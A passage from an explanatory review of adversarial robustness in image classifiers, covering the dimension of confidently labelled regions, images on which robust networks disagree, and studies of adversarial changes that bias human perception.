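
where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the image and the centre are two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average squared difference between such numbers is 1/6. The second term covers the other d directions, and it is zero if the ellipsoid is large enough to reach the image.

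With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions, which is nearly the same as the squared distance between two random images. In a simulation with an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 directions, the squared distance fell to about 50.

The model shows a trend but doesn't account for attacks with the usual budget. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it by only 1.7.

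High dimension also doesn't guarantee that errors are close to real pictures. In the example where a picture consists of two numbers, the classifier that uses only the sign of x1 assigns half the plane to each class. Both sets have the full two dimensions, yet every training picture is a distance of 1 from the nearest error. Robustness depends on how close the boundary is to real pictures, which the dimension of the whole set doesn't measure. However, Salvatore and colleagues compared the distance to the "truck" class from noise with the distance from photographs of other classes, and the two were closely related across networks. In existing networks, the distance from noise is therefore a reasonable guide to the distance from photographs.

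### The correlation across 18 networks

If high dimension causes vulnerability, more robust networks should have sets of lower dimension that lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. As the dimension fell, the average squared distance from a random image rose from nearly zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. None of these networks was trained to reduce the dimension.

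This correlation is weaker evidence for the causal claim than it may seem, because the two measurements are not independent. Sampling starts from noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network label noise "cat", the samples are still almost pure noise, so their dimension is almost that of noise. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, practically the figure for the standard network. That figure shows that almost any noise image is a tiny step from a confident label, which the short distance also shows.

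Cause and effect could also be reversed. Adversarial training makes a network's outputs change more slowly as a picture changes, so a noise image has to change more before the network reaches 90% confidence. The samples then have more in common, and their dimension falls. Robust networks are also less confident in general, which makes the 90% threshold harder to reach. Their confidence on test pictures they label correctly is typically 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for standard networks.

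Salvatore and colleagues show a causal link only in the ellipsoid model. A direct test would be to train a network to shrink these sets by a method other than adversarial training and then measure its robust accuracy.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

We can't tell from the dimension of a set whether networks and people draw the line between two classes in the same place. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) proposed testing this with images that two networks label differently. At least one network must be wrong about each image, so researchers don't have to assume that an altered picture keeps its original label.

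Golan and colleagues showed such images to 30 people, who rated how likely each digit was to be present. When both classifiers were ordinary networks, people usually could not recognise any digit, even if one of the networks had trained on varied images without digits. This is further evidence that such training covers only some fooling images. ABS, the generative classifier with one model for each digit, predicted people's ratings best. On CIFAR-10, the best predictor was a network that learned the distribution of pictures as well as their labels.

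Unrecognisable images reveal little about the border between, say, lions and racing cars. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore made images that contain object-like shapes. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with robust accuracies from 42% to 62% at 4/255, and proceeded as follows:

1. They chose two networks and assigned each a different class, such as "lion" and "race car".
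2. They searched for an image to which each network gave a high probability of its assigned class. The search could use only images that BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, is able to produce.
3. They repeated the search from eight or more random starts and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement.

The procedure produced 1,008 images from six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Sixty people then chose between the two assigned classes without a time limit, and each image received ten judgements.

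On images designed to make two networks disagree, the four networks agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images that all ten people labelled the same way.

This result is partly due to how the images were selected. The two networks disagree on every image made with them, so each human answer matches exactly one of the two, and the average over the four networks has to be 50%. Individual networks could still have scored far apart. When Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The real scores therefore show that none of the four networks is clearly closer to people than the others, but not that robust networks agree with people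 only by chance on pictures in general.

Reznik and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap holds only for images chosen because strong robust networks disagreed about them. On ordinary photographs, the 17 networks choose the correct label from 1,000 classes 70% to 80% of the time, so with only two options they would match people on nearly all of them.

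More robust networks did not agree with people more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a weak relationship. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label stable only near the training pictures, and most of these images were not near any photograph. A network can therefore have high robust accuracy and still disagree with people about them.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, adjusted noise until it produced almost the same activity in one layer of a network as a photograph did. When they matched a late layer, the network gave the image the same label as the photograph, but people often could not recognise it at all. Some changes to training or design made these images easier for people to recognise, but the images from every network tested remained much harder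 to recognise than photographs. Some of the changes that helped did not make the network more robust to adversarial perturbations.

### Altered pictures that bias human choices

These comparisons treat human judgement as the correct answer, but people may also be vulnerable to small changes. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this by showing people altered pictures very briefly. They computed changes that fooled ten networks at once, because such changes are more likely to affect another system. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the picture as human vision does away from the centre of gaze. The budget was 32/255, four times the usual one. People could notice the changes, but with unlimited time they generally still saw the original object.

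Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". In the cat and dog test, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on altered pictures than on unaltered ones. To check whether the changes merely made the pictures less clear, the researchers also added the same changes upside down. Twenty-two of the 35 people were less accurate when the changes were the right way up than when they were upside down.

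A further test used pictures that showed neither of the two options, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog". More than half the time, people chose the class that the attack had targeted, so the changes influenced which error they made. One altered picture of a spider looked like a snake to four of the six people who saw it briefly.

The brief exposure leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the tested networks lack. People with unlimited time were not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback may make human vision robust, or that people may still be vulnerable, but only to changes that cannot be found using networks without feedback.

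Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that adversarial changes influence people's choices even without a time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of 2/255, people chose the version altered towards "cat" or another named class on 52% of trials. A neural network that had not been used to compute the changes made the matching choice on 85.3%. When people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16/255. The changes can therefore influence a choice between two nearly identical pictures, but they rarely make people misidentify an object.

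Researchers disagree about whether fooling images look to people anything like the labels networks give them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, report that people can often guess a network's label, even for images that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement fell to near chance when they controlled how the images and answer options were chosen. They attribute the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Even a correct guess does not show that a person sees the labelled object in the static.

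### Small changes that alter what people see

Image changes affected people much more strongly when researchers computed them on adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photographs by a Euclidean distance of up to 30. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would shift every colour value by about 20/255. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the researchers estimate that people can still recognise objects under random noise of length 30.

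Gaziv and colleagues showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. They first tried to change the pictures so that people would give any wrong answer. With changes of length 30 computed on a robust network, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. Changes of the same length computed on an ordinary network had very little effect.

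They then altered pictures to produce particular wrong answers, such as making a dog look like a crab. About 60% of people's answers matched the chosen target, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real picture of the target animal, within the same limit on the length of the change, did not produce this effect. The altered pictures disrupted people's answers about equally often when shown for 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the disruption doesn't depend on very brief exposure.

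With the most effective network, a change with a length of about 9 was enough for 10% of answers to match the target. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a greater length, 12.2. However, the attack limited only the total length, so it could change some values by more than 8/255.

Gaziv and colleagues also tested the altered pictures on a second robust network of the same design, trained from a different random start. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted that network's. For this kind of change, a robust network was fairly close to people in robustness.

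Brain recordings suggest that the underlying neurons are sensitive to even smaller changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, 2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object recognition pathway. Each day they used a network model of these sites to compute changes to pictures, showed the monkey the altered pictures and retrained the model on the responses. After six days, the sites were still about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks.

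The neurons may be more sensitive than the study found, because the attack relied on an imperfect model of them. But sensitive individual neurons don't make the animal's recognition equally fragile, since the brain can combine the responses of many neurons. The study measured neural responses, not whether the monkey still recognised the object.

### Human sight as the standard

Some attacks also change what people see, so a classifier should not always have to give an altered picture its original label. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an altered picture no longer shows a real scene, so its correct label is not obvious. They assume that the label people gave to the original still applies, and check that people with unlimited time agree. This assumption holds for their pictures but fails for many made by Gaziv and colleagues. If most viewers call an altered dog a crab, a network that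 does the same has not made an adversarial error. However, viewers had less than a second, and some might have recognised the dog with more time.

People need to check the altered pictures before anyone counts a change in the network's label as an error, as Bartoldson and colleagues did for their best network. This check matters most for robust networks, because attacks on them are the most likely to change what people see.

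The available measurements may make people look more robust than they are. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so every attack on people must use changes computed on a network. Such indirect attacks caused far fewer errors in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network than direct ones did. Reznik and colleagues note that individual people could also have weaknesses of their own that such experiments would not reveal. The same problem affects the twofold difference that Gaziv and colleagues measured. Their second network had the same design and training method as the one used to compute the changes, so the changes were more likely to fool it than people.
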